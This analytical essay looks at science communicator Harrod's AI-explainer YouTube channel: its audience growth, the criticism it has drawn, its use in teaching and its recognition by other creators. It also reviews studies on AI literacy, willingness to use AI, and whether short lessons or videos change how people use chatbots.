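The channel gained roughly 23,000 subscribers a year up to August 2021, but only about 4,500 a year from then until February 2025. Growth likely slowed in part because Harrod was making fewer videos. When she announced a new newsletter in August 2024, she joked in *v0* about "accidentally taking an extended break from making content". Demand may also have fallen, because fewer students needed her exam-monitoring video once campuses reopened. It isn't possible to tell from the subscriber count how much each cause contributed.

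She sent that announcement to "a few hundred people" when her YouTube channel had tens of thousands of subscribers. Subscribing takes one click, and people who lose interest often never unsubscribe, so the subscriber count is a poor measure of how many people still watch.

Harrod had posted more than 130 videos by early 2021, so her 2.42 million views average fewer than 19,000 per video. A typical video probably had far fewer, since one popular video can raise the average. Some viewers will have left before the end, but a teacher who shows a video to a class of 30 adds only one view.

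Harrod told NameOfUser57 that she would ideally like to get YouTube's award for 100,000 subscribers before finishing her PhD, but was otherwise "not that concerned with views and subscribers". She probably missed the target, since at the growth rate of the previous few years she would have had about 91,000 subscribers when she graduated in May 2026.

### Comments and criticism

In the first or second year of Harrod's channel, when it was small, an excited viewer ran at her yelling her name while she was waiting for a train near MIT. She told 6 'P's in AI Pods that she had thought it was an attack. "I'm glad you like my content, but please don't do that," she said of the encounter.

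Harrod told MIT News about comments from people curious about uses of AI they had never heard of. These comments are closer to what she wanted from the channel, and they suggest that she was reaching people outside the field. But she chose which comments to mention, and someone can become curious about exam monitors without learning how they work.

The clearest criticism on record is of an early video about AI and DOTA 2, an online game between two teams of five. Harrod told NameOfUser57 that it was probably her least favourite of her videos, and that the comments had revealed gaps in her knowledge of the game.

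The best-known AI project on DOTA 2 in those years was OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 in a match limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Harrod's video may not have covered this system, but the match illustrates the problem of explaining AI without knowing the game. A presenter who knows machine learning but not DOTA 2 can report the restriction but, unlike regular players, can't say how much easier it made the game.

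Comments are a good check on explanations of a subject like this because many viewers know more about it than the presenter. They are much less useful for a video on exam monitoring, because the companies keep most of their methods private and few students could tell whether an explanation was wrong.

There seems to be no detailed published criticism of her other videos. That is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because hardly anyone reviews individual videos on a channel of this size. In her 2025 interview, Harrod's account of the health-care algorithm missed the most important point, that the algorithm was predicting cost, and her interviewer, who writes regularly about AI, didn't question it.

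Some people have doubts about Harrod's work rather than her explanations. She told 6 'P's in AI Pods that people who know her public criticism of AI are often confused that she also helps companies adopt it. She also said that she sees trust as a matter of consistency. She hopes her followers know what to expect from her, and if they don't want it, "that's fine". This is a reasonable way to treat an audience, but consistency is a low standard for an explainer, who could be consistently wrong.

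### Use in teaching

The American schools initiative AI4K12 lists the whole channel under "General AI", for middle school through adult. The entry includes no assessment of the channel. It also doesn't include recommended videos, suggested ages for individual videos or a description of what a class might learn from them, so a teacher would have to search the channel for something suitable.

If the video is Harrod's, the seven-question quiz on a video about AI proctors is better evidence of use in teaching, because somebody watched it closely enough to write questions for university students. No results are available, and a student could answer most of the questions by remembering what the video covered.

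Teachers have also consulted Harrod directly. In May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT came out, she appeared on Science is Cool Unplugged, a podcast from the classroom-science company PocketLab. She explained how systems like ChatGPT work and discussed with the host how students could use AI in class, what they should avoid and how teachers could prepare them for the future. The podcast introduced her as "an artificial intelligence expert". Its description links to her channel but doesn't mention any teacher using the videos with students.

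### Recognition by other science communicators

Other YouTubers noticed Harrod while her channel was fairly small. When NameOfUser57 asked which was the largest channel subscribed to hers, she named Real Engineering, "followed very closely by MinuteEarth". Both make educational videos for audiences many times the size of hers. AsapSCIENCE, another large science channel, mentioned her in an August 2020 video about diversity in science. A few months later, Tom Scott invited her to make his deepfake.

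She also joined the Inquisitive Fellowship, through which the science channel Vsauce invests in educational creators on YouTube. This investment is a stronger endorsement than a mention or a subscription, but it supported her and her future work and was not a review of the videos she had already made.

The comedy podcast SciShow Tangents also invited her as an expert guest for its episode on machine learning. Its producers evidently thought she knew the subject and could talk about it entertainingly. Those are good reasons to invite her, but the producers may not have checked how well her videos explain machine learning.

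These people also know one another. Harrod said that one of her favourite things about being a YouTuber was the "smart YouTuber" community, and Real Engineering's videos are on Nebula alongside hers. Their good opinion has some value because they know how hard it is to explain a technical subject on camera. But it is less independent than a stranger's review would be, and they already understand far more science than the viewers she is trying to reach.

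### AI literacy and the appeal of AI

There seems to be no study of whether people learn from Harrod's videos. Researchers have studied what is associated with AI literacy, and Harrod described one such paper to 6 'P's in AI Pods, in which people who knew less about AI were more likely to use it. She didn't name it, but it is almost certainly *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In the abstract, Tully, Longoni and Appel warn that efforts to demystify AI "may inadvertently reduce its appeal". In an earlier abstract, in the repository of Longoni's university, they add that keeping "an aura of magic" around AI could help adoption, which is even closer to what Harrod remembered.

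Most people expect the opposite. Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurance company whether they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more or less about AI, and all 36 chose those who knew more.

The researchers then compared AI literacy with willingness to use AI in seven studies. The first used averages for 27 countries, and the other six involved about 4,700 people. These six studies measured AI literacy with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions instead of asking people to rate their own knowledge.

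In one study, 234 undergraduates rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right on the test typically gave ratings about half a point lower. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, those who got ten more questions right typically leaned about one point further, on a seven-point scale, towards having a human do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story.

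Tully and colleagues attribute this to how magical AI seems. People who don't know how a program can write a joke without a sense of humour are more likely to be in awe of it, which makes them keener to use it. If so, the pattern should weaken for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and in the last study it reversed. People who got five more questions right were about 0.6 points less keen on AI for tasks such as writing an opinion piece, but about 0.4 points keener on it for tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources.

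Harrod's summary was that less AI-literate people fall for hype and magical thinking. The claim about magical thinking fits the paper well, but the claim about hype is more doubtful. In the study that asked about AI's capability and its effects on humanity, people with lower AI literacy scores thought AI was less capable and were more afraid of those effects, yet they were more willing to use it.

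She also said that people become more critical as they become more AI-literate. That may be true, but the researchers compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and those people could differ in other ways. In one study, AI literacy was strongly correlated with general knowledge. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this and several other differences, but they can't have measured everything. They say future research should test how teaching people about AI affects their willingness to use it.

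*Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (American Marketing Association, 2025) reports a finding that is awkward for anyone selling AI, and includes a discussion question about where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading consumers. An educator like Harrod has an easier choice, because she aims to give people reasonable expectations. A viewer who stops asking a chatbot for opinions but starts using it to check sources may well have acquired them. Counting how many viewers take up or give up AI would not measure this change.

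### Experiments on teaching people about AI

Teaching people about AI doesn't necessarily make them like it less. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an online course for the general public, with recorded lectures, live sessions and written reflections. Participants' AI literacy and positive attitudes towards AI both increased. However, only 169 of the 343 registrants finished, and those who disliked the subject were probably more likely to drop out. The result is compatible with the surveys by Tully and colleagues, in which more knowledgeable participants rated AI's abilities more highly and feared it less, though they were less keen to use it.

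In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to watch an 11-minute YouTube video on the history of AI or to complete an interactive tutorial. The video was closer in length to one of Harrod's than a course would be. In the tutorial, participants played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and then chose between two acceptable replies, while a score showed how well they were doing.

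Afterwards, the tutorial group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, against 51.4 for the video group. When a chatbot tried to persuade participants, the tutorial group's odds of giving it money or choosing the hotel it promoted were 42% lower, though the estimate was imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero.

The comparison isn't a fair test of video as a format, because the tutorial explained how language models work and included examples of manipulation, while the video was about history. A video with the tutorial's content might have done just as well. The researchers also asked about literacy only after the lesson, so their results don't show whether the video taught its viewers anything. They measured trust in AI before and after, and it fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups. The study had no comparison group without a lesson,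 so it is hard to know how much of this fall the video caused.

A randomised trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, provides the best evidence that a short video can change what people intend to do. They recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, and who therefore match Harrod's intended audience better than most research volunteers do. One group watched an animation about using ChatGPT safely for health questions, and another saw similar advice as a set of images. The trial register ANZCTR lists the animation as under five minutes long.

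The published analysis covers 592 people. In the preprint, which included 599, participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems on a five-point scale. The average was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 for those who saw the images and 2.42 for those who watched the animation. Neither lesson made a detectable difference for lower-risk questions. Both lesson groups knew more about ChatGPT than the control group and trusted it less.

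The animation made people more cautious where caution mattered most, without putting them off ChatGPT altogether. However, the trial measured only intentions, which may differ from what people would do when they had a worrying symptom. People who have just watched a safety message may also give the answer they think the researchers want.

The animation also had an easier task than some of Harrod's videos, because its viewers could choose whether to ask ChatGPT. Students usually can't refuse an exam monitor, so asking what they intend to do would reveal little. A better test of her most-watched video would be whether a student could explain to a university why an automatic flag isn't proof of cheating.
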